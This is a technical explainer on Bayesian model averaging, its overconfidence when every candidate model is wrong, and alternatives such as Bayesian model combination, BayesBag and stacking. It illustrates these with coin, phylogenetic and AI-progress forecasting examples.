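The sum in the denominator runs over all the models and makes the weights add up to one. Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011) define P(Mₖ) as the probability that model Mₖ is correct, given that one of the listed models is.

Lifland's three growth curves for METR's time horizon, with the weights he gave them, are a convenient example because at most one curve can be correct. Suppose the only new evidence is an estimate that the fifth doubling took 4.5 months, and that such estimates are typically off by about 30 per cent in either direction.

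| Growth curve | Old weight | Predicted fifth doubling | Relative probability of the estimate | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 3.0 months | 0.37 | 25% |
| Exponential | 45% | 4.5 months | 1 | 68% |
| Subexponential | 10% | 6.6 months | 0.45 | 7% |

The last column is each old weight times the relative probability, rescaled so that the column sums to one. The ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the data is their *Bayes factor*. Here it is 1 / 0.37, or 2.7, in favour of exponential over superexponential growth. The odds between two models after seeing the data are the odds before, times the Bayes factor.

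### The marginal likelihood

These curves had no adjustable numbers. If a model has parameters θ, the probability it gave to the data is an average over its prior on them:

p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

This average is the *marginal likelihood*. Its formula resembles the one for the predictive distribution, but it uses the parameter probabilities from before the data were observed, so it measures how well the model predicts the data without being fitted to them.

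The marginal likelihood penalizes a model for spreading its prior widely. Suppose that two models both assume a constant doubling time. One spreads its prior evenly between 4 and 6 months, the other between 1 and 21 months, and the data then show that the doubling time is very close to 5 months. The narrow model's prior density there was 0.5 per month and the wide model's was 0.05, so the narrow model's marginal likelihood is ten times as large. Both models now make the same forecasts, but the wide one had put most of its probability on doubling times that turned out to be wrong. If the data had pointed to 9 months, the narrow model's marginal likelihood would have been close to zero.

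The same arithmetic usually gives complicated models less weight, without a separate penalty for complexity, because extra parameters tend to spread a model's predictions over more possible data sets.

### How a small lead adds up

The marginal likelihood also has a simple connection to the log score. By the rules of probability, the chance of a whole series of observations is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

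p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = p(y₁ | M) × p(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

Each factor is the model's forecast of the next observation after learning from the earlier ones. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is therefore the model's total log score over the series. Its weight is proportional to its prior probability times *e* raised to that total.

Suppose one of two models leads the other by an average of 0.05 in log score per observation. This means it gave, on average, about 5 per cent more probability to what happened, for example 42 per cent instead of 40. After 100 observations its total lead is 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, if the two models began with equal weights, the odds are now 148 to 1 in its favour and its weight is 148/149, or 99.3 per cent.

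| Observations | Bayes factor | Leader's weight, starting from 50% | Leader's weight, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 12 | 92% | 11% |
| 100 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 200 | about 22,000 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

With 200 observations, the analyst's starting weights hardly matter. An advantage that few people would notice in a single forecast has added up until the other model has almost no weight in the mixture.

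### Sensitivity to the priors inside each model

The penalty for a wide prior is reasonable when the width reflects a considered opinion, but often it doesn't. An analyst who knows little about a parameter may choose a very wide prior to avoid influencing the estimate. This is usually harmless with only one model.

Suppose measurements put the growth of effective compute at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard error of 0.2. A fixed-rate model sets growth at exactly 0.3. A free-rate model gives the rate a normal prior centred on zero. The two models start with equal weights, and the fixed-rate model's marginal likelihood is 1.21.

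| Standard deviation of the free-rate prior | Free-rate estimate of growth | Free-rate marginal likelihood | Free-rate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0040 | 0.3% |

Widening the prior from 10 to 100 moves the estimate by only 0.0002 but divides the marginal likelihood by ten, which is the effect Gelman warned about. If transformative AI needs six more orders of magnitude, the free-rate model predicts it in about 12 years and the fixed-rate model in 20. The earlier date gets a fifth of the weight or almost none, depending on the width of the prior, which the analyst may have picked without much thought.

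The statistician Simpson, a co-author of Gelman's, explains the effect in a blog post by treating the model as a way to simulate data. One draws a parameter value from the prior, then draws data from the model with that value. The marginal likelihood is the density of such simulated data at the observed data. Every part of the prior contributes to the simulation, including the implausible parts. When the prior on growth has a standard deviation of 10, about three quarters of the draws have effective compute growing or shrinking more than a thousandfold every year. An *improper* prior, which is spread evenly over an infinite range, can't generate data, so analysts can't use one to compute a Bayes factor.

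Steel warns that the weights remain sensitive to the priors however large the sample grows, although estimates within a given model are usually much more robust. This is because a model with a very wide prior forecasts the first observation terribly. After learning from that observation it predicts about as well as a model with a narrower prior, so its running log score never recovers the initial loss. If it gave the first observation a tenth of the density that the other model did, it falls behind by 2.3 in log score, and even a model that then gains 0.05 per observation needs 46 observations to make that up.

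Anyone who uses BMA should therefore simulate data from each model, narrow any prior that produces absurd results, and report the weights under several defensible prior widths. Simpson goes further and advises against using the marginal likelihood to compare or average models. Simpson instead recommends judging models by how well they predict after being fitted to data, as stacking does.

### Domingos's experiments

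Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, found that BMA made consistently more errors than bagging or partitioning when combining rule sets, which sort cases into classes by if-then rules. *Bagging* trains a model on each of many random samples drawn with replacement from the training data, and gives every model one vote. Partitioning trains each model on a separate part of the data. Machine learning researchers had seldom used BMA before this study, although in theory it is the best way to combine learned models.

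Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, reproduce Domingos's results for 26 data sets, on subjects such as hepatitis, credit and soybeans. On average, BMA classified 76.55 per cent of cases correctly, slightly fewer than a single model (76.89 per cent), while bagging classified 78.68 per cent correctly. Bagging was more accurate than BMA on 19 of the data sets and less accurate on five.

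An earlier experiment isolates the weights as the cause. Domingos, in *Why Does Bagging Work* (1997), trained 25 decision trees on random samples from each of 26 databases, then compared equal votes with BMA weights for the same trees. Equal votes gave fewer errors on a large majority of the databases, and the result was similar with 10, 50 or 100 trees. The trees that fitted their own samples better also tended to do better on the cases left out of those samples, so BMA usually favoured the right trees but gave them far too much weight.

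The size of the weights follows from how these experiments compute the likelihood. They assume that each case has a probability ε of carrying the wrong label. A model that classifies r cases out of n correctly then has a likelihood of

(1 − ε)ʳ εⁿ⁻ʳ

with ε usually set to the model's own error rate. Monteith and colleagues compare a model that gets 95 cases out of 100 right with one that gets 94. The first receives 17 times the weight of the second because of a single case. With the same accuracies on 1,000 cases, the ratio would be more than two trillion.

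*Bayesian Model Averaging in Rule Induction* (Domingos, 1997) reports other tests in which all but one of the models often had no influence on the result, even when their accuracies differed little. One test averaged over every possible rule of a certain kind for trading foreign currency, and the outcome was typically the same as using the single best rule. Domingos concluded in 2000 that BMA has a marked tendency to overfit, relying too much on whatever happened to fit the training data best.

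### Soft model selection

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that these results were not surprising and that BMA was not at fault, because people had used it to combine models, which it does not do. BMA calculates the probability of the next observation on the assumption that exactly one of the models produced all the data. Its weights measure uncertainty about which model that was. This uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate, so more than one model keeps an appreciable weight only while the data are too few to tell them apart. Minka calls this "soft model selection".

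A small example shows how BMA differs from combining models. Three overlapping circles lie on a plane, and a point belongs to class "o" if it falls inside at least two of them. Each of three models uses a different circle and predicts "o" for every point inside it. An equal vote among the models is always right, because the class is defined by the same two-out-of-three rule. With few data, BMA weights the models almost equally. As the training set grows, it moves weight towards the model with the topmost circle, which happens to fit slightly better than the others, and its accuracy on new points falls.

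Minka points out that if two models have error rates of 20 and 19.99 per cent, BMA will eventually put all its weight on the better one. Under the likelihood formula with ε at 20 per cent, each extra correct answer multiplies a model's odds by four. After 36,000 cases the better model should be ahead by about 3.6 correct answers, which gives odds of about 148 to 1. Luck could easily hide so small a lead for a long time, though not indefinitely.

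A different reason combining models can help is that a weighted vote can express rules that no single member can. Minka credits this point to Domingos, whose 1997 study of bagging tested it by training a single rule set to imitate the vote of the bagged models. In 18 of the 22 databases where bagging had helped, this rule set also made fewer errors than one learned directly from the data. On average, it achieved about 60 per cent of bagging's improvement. It was typically two to six times as complex as the directly learned rules, so the vote expressed a more complex hypothesis than the individual models did.

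Minka's distinction also applies to forecasts of arrival dates. BMA suits Lifland's growth curves because they are mutually exclusive, but it doesn't suit the AI Futures Project's three methods for forecasting the automated coder's arrival, which can be combined. Given enough data, BMA would still discard two of those methods, even if they had predicted almost as well as the third.

### A prior on combinations

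Minka's repair keeps Bayes' theorem and changes the hypotheses. The analyst assumes that some weighted combination of the models produced the data, and asks which combination it was. Each hypothesis is now a complete set of weights. If e stands for one such set, the forecast is

p(ỹ | y) = Σₑ P(e | y) p(ỹ | e)

The uncertainty still vanishes as data accumulate, but it now concerns which combination of models is best. In the circle example, this method converges on giving each model an equal vote.

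Monteith and colleagues tried the idea under the name *Bayesian model combination*. They took ten decision trees made by bagging, gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, and rescaled the weights to sum to one. They went through all 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sets of weights, giving each the same prior probability and updating it with the likelihood formula they used for BMA. In a second version, they drew sets at random, three at a time, and after each batch shifted the sampling towards the best set they had found. They also tested *boosting*, which focuses each new model's training on cases that earlier models got wrong.

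| Method | Average accuracy on 50 data sets |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 82.37% |
| Bagging | 82.79% |
| Boosting | 83.62% |
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.64% |
| Bayesian model combination, fixed grid | 83.93% |
| Bayesian model combination, random sampling | 84.02% |

BMA again came last. The fixed-grid version of the repair was more accurate than BMA on 33 data sets, less accurate on 12 and equal on five. The difference in average accuracy overstates the typical difference, because four data sets account for about two thirds of it. On one of these, a yeast data set, BMA's accuracy was 31 per cent and the repair's was 60 per cent.

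A statistical test that uses only each method's rank on each data set supports the improvement over BMA and over a single tree. The improvement over bagging was barely significant, and only for the random-sampling version. Neither version was significantly better than boosting, although Monteith and colleagues wrote that even their simplest version outperformed it.

These experiments all measure how many labels are correct, but an arrival-date forecast needs accurate probabilities, so the experiments are only indirect evidence here. The results also depend on the choice of data sets. *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging* (2006) found that approximate forms of BMA did better than both boosting and bagging in deliberately hard conditions, such as many classes or many wrong labels, where it is very uncertain which model is right. Minka had also doubted whether benchmark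 collections are a good way to study a method, because they mostly measure how well it performs when its assumptions fail.

### When Bayesian model averaging is the right tool

If the problem is M-closed and the priors are right, no method beats BMA on average. Suppose we draw a model with the probabilities P(Mₖ), draw its parameters from that model's prior, and generate the data from it. By the rules of probability, the BMA mixture is then the correct distribution for the next observation. Because the log score is proper, every other forecast has a lower expected score. This expectation averages over all the models we might have drawn. If we drew one with a prior probability of 1 per cent, someone who had trusted that model from the start would do better than BMA for a while.

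In an M-closed problem, BMA's concentration on a single model as evidence grows does no harm, because that model is the true one. Monteith and colleagues built a task to check this, using the five layers of a small neural network as the models. One layer could reproduce the right answers exactly. BMA's error was 0.006, against 0.071 for bagging. On another task, a surface shaped like an egg carton, BMA's error was 0.270, against 0.109 for bagging.

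Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, give conditions for a weaker guarantee, that BMA's predictions are eventually at least as good as those of any single model in the average. This is consistent with Minka's example, where BMA matches the best circle and the equal vote is better than any circle.

The best-known practical evidence for BMA also compares it with single models. It comes from *Bayesian model averaging* by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), the source of the warning about over-confident inferences that Kaplan quotes. *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*, by Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), summarises one example from the 1999 paper, which uses a clinical trial of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. Each model used a different selection from 15 variables that might help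 to predict survival. The most probable model had only 17 per cent of the total probability, and the model two earlier researchers had chosen had 5 per cent.

Hoeting and colleagues fitted the models to half of the patients and predicted survival in the other half, of whom 61 died. BMA's log score was 3.6 points higher than that of a model chosen by *stepwise selection*, a standard procedure that drops unhelpful variables one at a time. That is about 0.06 per death, close to the 0.05 in the earlier example. Among the patients BMA classed as high-risk, 81 per cent died, compared with 75 per cent of those the stepwise model classed as high-risk and 72 per cent of those the most probable single model did.

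In a comment published with the paper, the statistician David Draper was not impressed by the death rates, which each have a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points and come from a single random division of the patients. He thought that repeating the division many times would probably show a statistically significant advantage for BMA, but one of little practical importance.

BMA did somewhat better in a second example, which predicted body fat from 13 measurements such as weight and wrist size. The most probable model had a probability of 14 per cent. Draper's model with all 13 measurements gave 90 per cent prediction intervals that contained 86 per cent of the new cases. BMA did at least as well as this full model, while the models chosen by standard selection methods all did worse. Draper suspected that BMA helps most when there are few observations for each candidate variable. With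 about 2,500 simulated cases instead of the original 251, the full model's intervals contained 89 per cent of new cases, which left very little for BMA to correct.

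## Why Bayesian model averaging is overconfident when no model is true

Concentrating on a single model is harmless when the true model is on the list, but BMA also does this when every model is wrong. With enough data, as Yao and colleagues note, it then puts nearly all its weight on the model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, even if a blend of several would predict much better.

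Each new observation changes the log odds between models 1 and 2 by the difference in their log scores. On average that difference is

KL(p‖q₂) − KL(p‖q₁)

where p is the true distribution and q₁ and q₂ are the models' forecasts. Any gap between the two divergences, however small, keeps adding up as data come in. The score of a blend of q₁ and q₂ never enters the sum, because, as Minka pointed out, BMA assumes that a single model produced all the data. If both models are equally far from the truth, the average change is zero and only chance moves the weights.

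### Two wrong models of a fair coin

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, work through the simplest case. A coin is fair, but one model puts the chance of heads at 0.4 and the other puts it at 0.6. The models start with equal weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

log odds = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5

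Because the coin is fair, heads minus tails is a *random walk*, which goes up or down by one with equal probability at every toss. Its average stays at zero, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, its standard deviation is 100. The log odds are heads minus tails multiplied by ln 1.5, which is 0.405, so their standard deviation is about 41.

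Both weights lie between 1 and 99 per cent only if the log odds lie between −4.6 and 4.6. After 10,000 tosses, only 11 head counts meet this condition, from 4,995 to 5,005.

| Tosses | Data sets that give one model more than 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.1% |

Chance decides which model wins. With 5,050 heads, one standard deviation above the average, the odds favour the 0.6 model by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, and with 4,950 heads they favour the other model by the same amount. The winner can also change with more tosses. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, point out that a model's probability may keep swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0 however large the data set grows.

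BMA's forecast for the next toss is therefore almost always close to 0.4 or 0.6, while an equal blend of the two models gives the correct probability, 0.5.

Errors of this kind are rare when one of the models is true. If two models start with equal weights and one is true, the chance that the false one ends up with more than 99 per cent of the weight is at most 1 in 99, for any pair of models and any number of observations. In the coin example, where both models are wrong, each gets that much weight in about 46 per cent of data sets of 10,000 tosses.

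The analyst could have seen from the data that the 0.6 model was wrong. Under that model, 10,000 tosses should give about 6,000 heads with a standard deviation of 49, so 5,050 heads is 19 standard deviations too few. The weights don't show this because they depend only on how the models compare with each other. An analyst has to check separately whether each model could plausibly have produced the data.

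### When one model is slightly better

Two models are rarely wrong by exactly the same amount. Even when one is nearer the truth, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", as Yang and Zhu put it. They also compare a model that assigns a probability of 0.42 with one that assigns 0.6. The first is nearer the truth, and its weight approaches 100 per cent as the number of tosses grows, but in 14.8 per cent of data sets of 1,000 tosses the worse model gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. The worse model gets that much weight in more than 1 per cent of data sets at every sample size from 36 tosses to 11,611.

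The better model gains an average of 0.0074 in log score per toss, so after 1,000 tosses its average lead is 7.4. But the standard deviation of the lead is 11.5, so the worse model can easily be far ahead. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the better model eventually gets far ahead.

The trouble arises because the models err in opposite directions. If the models were instead 0.4 and 0.42, the better one would have the same average lead of 7.4 after 1,000 tosses, but with a standard deviation of only 1.3. An unusual run of heads would hurt both almost equally, whereas it helps the 0.6 model and hurts the 0.42 model.

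### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods give some evolutionary trees spuriously high probabilities. Biologists use these methods to calculate the probability of each possible tree from genetic sequences. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave the most probable tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites in the DNA. Probabilities of 100 per cent have since become so common that biologists often report only the lower ones. Some of these very high probabilities must be spurious, because analysts have obtained conflicting trees, each with very high probability, from protein sequences and from the DNA that encodes them.

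One of Yang and Zhu's simulations is analogous to the fair coin example. Four species branch off from a single point, so no two are more closely related than any other two. Some sites in the simulated DNA change faster than others, but the analysis assumes that all change at the same rate. It compares three equally wrong trees, each of which groups the species into two pairs. The share of data sets in which one tree received more than 99 per cent of the posterior probability rose from 8 per cent with the shortest sequences to 97 per cent with the longest.

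In another simulation, one of the three trees was correct, but the branch separating its two pairs was very short. The analysis again made the false assumption about rates. Yang and Zhu simulated 1,000 data sets of each length.

| DNA sites | A wrong tree gets more than 95% | A wrong tree gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 26.6% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 11.5% | 9.7% |
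| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Increasing the number of sites from 1,000 to 10,000 made near-certainty about a wrong tree four times as common. The simulations show that this mechanism can produce spurious certainty, but not how much of the certainty in published trees comes from it. Yang and Zhu considered another explanation, that neighbouring sites do not evolve independently and so carry less information than the analysis assumes. They doubted it because the probabilities are more extreme in the parts of the genome where sites are probably close to independent.

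Adding a fair coin to the list of models would solve the coin problem, so a defender of BMA could blame the analyst for leaving out the true model. Yang and Zhu reply that biologists have spent three decades building richer models of evolution, and that a method of inference should not be so sensitive to the faults that remain. In their field, the equivalent of the fair coin is a tree in which several species split at once, which may be biologically implausible. Forecasters of AI arrival dates are worse off because they do not know which model to add.

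### Economic models and brain scans

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same behaviour in two influential studies. The first compared nine versions of a model of seven economic time series, the type of model that central banks use for policy analysis. One version had a probability of 0.99. To see how much that result depended on the particular data, Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 new data sets with the *bootstrap*, which draws from the original data with replacement. They drew blocks of consecutive observations to preserve the connections between neighbouring dates.

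In 35 per cent of these, one version had a probability above 0.99, but five different versions reached that level. The original researchers carried on with the base version even though their own result gave it a probability of 0.01.

The second study used brain scans of people listening to speech to work out which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The calculation gave one region a probability of 1.00. Oelrich and colleagues then drew 10,000 new samples from the 25 people. Most of the new samples strongly favoured the same region, but a noticeable minority just as strongly favoured another, and few were inconclusive.

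To find out when this happens, they derived the variance of the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions, that is, how much it would differ from one data set to the next. If both models assume a noise variance of σ² and the true noise variance is σ₀², the result is

Var(log B) = (σ₀²/σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/σ² + ½ (σ₀²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the models' best approximations to the true averages. The first term is large when these lie far apart, as they do for 0.42 and 0.6 but not for 0.4 and 0.42. H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into each model's fitted values, and the second term measures the flexibility that the models do not share. Both terms grow when the models underestimate the noise. If the models assume half the true variance, the ratio σ₀²/σ² is 2 instead of 1, which by itself doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

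The formula covers only simple regressions, but it casts doubt on the common strategy of including widely different models, which Draper recommended as a way to cover the full range of uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues agree with this strategy if there are enough models to fill the gaps between them, but they find that the weights are very likely to be overconfident when the models are few and widely separated. The models in Epoch AI's review are a small and varied set of this kind. The result also supports Gelman's advice to connect rival models through a continuous parameter, since every model in such a family has close neighbours.

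### Certain weights and certain forecasts

A weight of 99 per cent on a wrong model spoils the combined forecast only where the models' predictions differ. In an example from Yang and Zhu, a laboratory balance has no bias, but one model assumes that it reads too low by some unknown amount and the other that it reads too high. As measurements accumulate, both models estimate a bias closer and closer to zero. If both models describe the measurement noise correctly, the first model's weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even in a very large data set. By then the two forecasts are almost identical, so the weights barely affect the combined forecast.

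The same weights can be harmless for one question and damaging for another, as with the growth curves for METR's time horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.5 months under exponential growth and about 4.1 under superexponential growth, so being certain of the wrong curve would shift a forecast of the second doubling by less than half a month. But reaching a horizon of ten years takes 73 months under exponential growth and 37 under superexponential growth, ignoring any speedup from AI. An equal mixture gives a 50 per cent chance that reaching it takes more than four years, whereas BMA might give nearly 0 or nearly 100 per cent.

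A mixture can still forecast badly when its weights are moderate. Suppose we forecast the number of heads in the next 1,000 tosses of the fair coin. The 0.4 model predicts about 400 and the 0.6 model about 600, each with a standard deviation of 15. An equal mixture has peaks at 400 and 600, and it gives the most likely result, 500, the same tiny probability as each model does alone. The models' errors cancel in a forecast of one toss but not in a forecast of the total. Similarly, if every model of AI progress gives a negligible probability to the true arrival date, so does every mixture of them.

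### Moving the true model off the list

Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, measured how much accuracy BMA loses as the true model moves away from the models on the list. One experiment used three regression models of the same outcome. The first included variables 1 to 3, the second 4 to 6 and the third 7 to 9, while two further variables appeared in none of them. Clarke simulated samples of 100 observations from four different true models and compared BMA with stacking, which chooses weights by performance on held-out data, and with using only the most probable model. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated coefficients, so lower is better.

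| Variables in the true model | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA did best when the true model was on the list. Stacking did better in the second and third rows, where the true model combined parts of several listed models. BMA was slightly ahead again in the last row. No listed model contains variables 10 or 11, so blending the models could not add them, and their effect resembled extra noise.

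Small mistakes in the shape of a relationship could also make BMA less accurate than stacking. When the outcome was a sum of three variables and the list contained that model, BMA had the lowest error. Clarke then raised two of the variables to the powers 0.8 and 1.2. On a list of clearly different models, BMA's error was 6.25 and that of the best form of stacking was 4.53. On a second list, whose models had more terms in common, the errors were much closer, at 6.25 and 6.17.

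BMA also did well when the list of models was dense. With every possible subset of four variables on the list, its error was within 0.03 of the error of the most carefully constrained form of stacking, even after Clarke added squares and products that no listed model contained. When a further test put the added terms on the same scale as the others, BMA tended to do better if the added terms were smooth, and stacking if they were large and had kinks or steep sections.

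Some of stacking's largest improvements over BMA do not carry over to mixtures of probability distributions, because they used weights that could be negative or did not sum to one. In one test, BMA's error was 1.61 and unrestricted stacking's was 0.56. With the restrictions that a mixture needs, stacking's error was 1.03, still much lower than BMA's. Yao and colleagues add that it is unsurprising that stacking does well on squared error, since BMA does not choose its weights to minimise squared error.

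### The case for keeping BMA

The statistician Edward George defended BMA by arguing that it still improves on selecting a single model. Clarke's table supports this, since the most probable model never has a lower error than BMA. The probability BMA gives to the whole data set is the sum of P(Mₖ) p(y | Mₖ) over the models, so it cannot be smaller than any one of those terms. BMA's total log score is therefore never more than ln(1/P(Mₖ)) below that of model k, even if every model is wrong. With two models and equal starting weights, BMA is at most ln 2, or about 0.7, behind the better one, however long the series.

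With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, BMA finishes 0.7 points behind the 0.6 model and 40 ahead of the 0.4 model. Someone who had to pick a model before the first toss would have done well to use BMA instead. But BMA also finishes about 184 points behind an equal blend. George's defence is a good argument for using BMA rather than selecting a single model, but not for using BMA when a blend is available.

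In BMA, each model is a possible state of the world. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, keep the Bayesian approach to decisions but make the models part of the action the analyst chooses. The analyst picks the weights that maximize expected utility, for example by minimizing expected squared error, without having to give any model a probability of being true.

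Calculating the expected utility requires the true distribution, which nobody can write down in an M-open problem. Stacking instead chooses weights by how well they predict observations left out of the fitting. Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, prove that with enough data the stacking weights minimise a posterior expected loss. A Bayesian can therefore replace BMA weights with stacking weights and still follow Bayesian decision theory.

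### Raising the likelihood to a power

Another fix reduces the influence of the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, multiply the prior by the likelihood raised to a power η, which they call the learning rate. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses η = 1, and with η = 0 the data have no effect.

They tested this on data for which the best prediction is a flat line at zero. About half the points are scattered randomly around the line, and the rest lie exactly at the origin. The candidate models are polynomials of degree up to 50, and all of them wrongly assume the same amount of noise everywhere. With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian averaging produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In similar experiments with other variables, as the sample grew, the weight moved towards more complicated models, although the simplest one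 was best.

The points at the origin cause the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right line. No single model can have little noise at the origin and a lot elsewhere, but a blend of many curves that agree at the origin and disagree elsewhere can imitate this pattern. Such a blend gets a good log score, but the average of its curves is a poor prediction.

Grünwald and van Ommen's method, *SafeBayes*, picks η by testing how well each value would have predicted the data one point at a time. It scores parameter values individually, so a blend can't score well by matching a distribution that no single model can produce. It chose an η of about 0.4 for the polynomials and predicted well. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayes is fine for anyone who cares about the log score, and that it is unclear how often real data behave like the data in the polynomial example.

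Using a fixed power η does little to reduce the overconfidence in the fair-coin example. It multiplies the log odds by η, so with 5,050 heads, η = 0.4 still leaves odds of about 11 million to 1. The log odds still follow a random walk, and although its steps are smaller, it still moves far from zero as the tosses accumulate. To keep the weights moderate, η would have to fall as the data set grows, to about 0.025 after 10,000 tosses.

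### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller's method, *BayesBag*, reduces the effect of luck in the data on the BMA weights. It creates about 100 new data sets by sampling observations from the original with replacement, calculates the weights for each, and averages those weights. If some of the new data sets strongly favour one model and others strongly favour its rival, the averaged weights are moderate.

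The averaged weights depend on the size of the new data sets. Suppose two wrong models are equally good and the original data set is very large. If the new data sets are as large as the original, a model's averaged weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which is better than the all-or-nothing weights of BMA. If the new data sets are much smaller, though not too small, the weight is close to one half. For N observations, Huggins and Miller suggest a default size of N^0.95, or N^0.75 if the models are badly wrong and data are plentiful.

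The next table applies these repairs to the coin after 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses.

| Method | Weight on the 0.6 model | Forecast chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | above 99.99% | 0.60 |
| Likelihood to the power 0.4 | above 99.99% | 0.60 |
| Likelihood to the power 0.025 | 73% | 0.55 |
| BayesBag, new data sets of 10,000 | 84% | 0.57 |
| BayesBag, new data sets of 1,000 | 62% | 0.52 |

BayesBag is also less likely than BMA to strongly favour the worse of two models. Huggins and Miller consider a case in which the better model's average lead is twice the standard deviation of the lead, as it is after about 9,600 tosses when 0.42 is compared with 0.6. BMA then overwhelmingly favours the worse model in about 1 data set in 50. BayesBag gives the worse model more than 90 per cent of the weight in only about 7 data sets in 100,000, when the new data sets it draws are as large as the original.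 When one of the models is true, BayesBag is slightly underconfident.

BayesBag requires about a hundred times as much computation, although the runs can be done in parallel. Its theory also assumes independent observations, so it can't be applied directly to most records of AI progress, where each value depends on earlier ones. BayesBag is also still a method for finding the best single model. With the 0.42 and 0.6 models, the blend that gives the correct probability for each toss puts a weight of 56 per cent on the first model, but with enough tosses BayesBag gives that model nearly 100 per cent.

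## Stacking: choosing weights by predictive performance

Stacking chooses the weights with which the mixture itself best predicts observations held back from the fitting. The question of which model is true never comes up. David Wolpert introduced the method in machine learning in 1992, and Leo Breiman studied how to constrain the weights in 1996. Both combined *point predictions*, which are single numbers without probabilities. Their weights minimise

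Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σₖ wₖ fₖ,₋ᵢ)²

where fₖ,₋ᵢ is model k's prediction of observation yᵢ after the analyst has fitted the model to all the other observations.

Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, credit Clyde and Iversen with bringing stacking into Bayesian statistics. Bayesians had made little use of it because it used only the mean of each predictive distribution. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, extended it to whole distributions and to any proper score. Smyth and Wolpert had already stacked density estimates in 1998, and the economists Geweke and Amisano had chosen weights by log score in 2011, but only for time series.

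### The objective

With the log score, the stacking weights maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

subject to the usual rule that weights are non-negative and sum to one. The symbol y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except yᵢ, so p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) is the *leave-one-out* density, the density that model k gives to an observation after learning from all the others. The inner sum is the mixture's density for that observation. BMA adds up each model's log score separately, whereas stacking adds up the log scores of the blend.

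Leaving the observation out matters because a model fitted to an observation predicts it too well. Suppose a model treats every value of a coin's chance of heads as equally likely beforehand, and four tosses give three heads and a tail. Fitted to all four, the model gives heads a probability of 0.67 and tails 0.33. The leave-one-out probabilities are 0.60 for each head and 0.20 for the tail. Flexible models gain the most from being fitted to the observations they predict, so they would get too much weight if those observations were not left out.

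Yao shows that BMA and stacking can both be seen as ways to find the weights with the highest expected log score. Computing that expectation requires a stand-in for the unknown true distribution. If the analyst uses the BMA mixture, the best weights are the BMA weights, whereas stacking uses the held-out data as the stand-in.

### One fit per model

Exact leave-one-out estimation requires fitting every model once for each observation. With eight models and the 3,020 households in one of the 2018 paper's data sets, this would take 24,160 fits. *Importance sampling* approximates the same densities with eight fits, one per model.

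A Bayesian fit normally produces a few thousand draws of the parameters, each in proportion to its probability given all the data. To undo the influence of yᵢ, one gives each draw θ a weight of 1/p(yᵢ | θ), so that parameter values which owed their popularity to yᵢ count for less. The leave-one-out density then works out as

p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) = 1 / (average of 1/p(yᵢ | θ) over the draws)

In the four-toss example, θ is the chance of heads. The average of 1/θ is 5/3, whose inverse is the 0.60 given above, and the average of 1/(1 − θ) is 5, whose inverse is 0.20.

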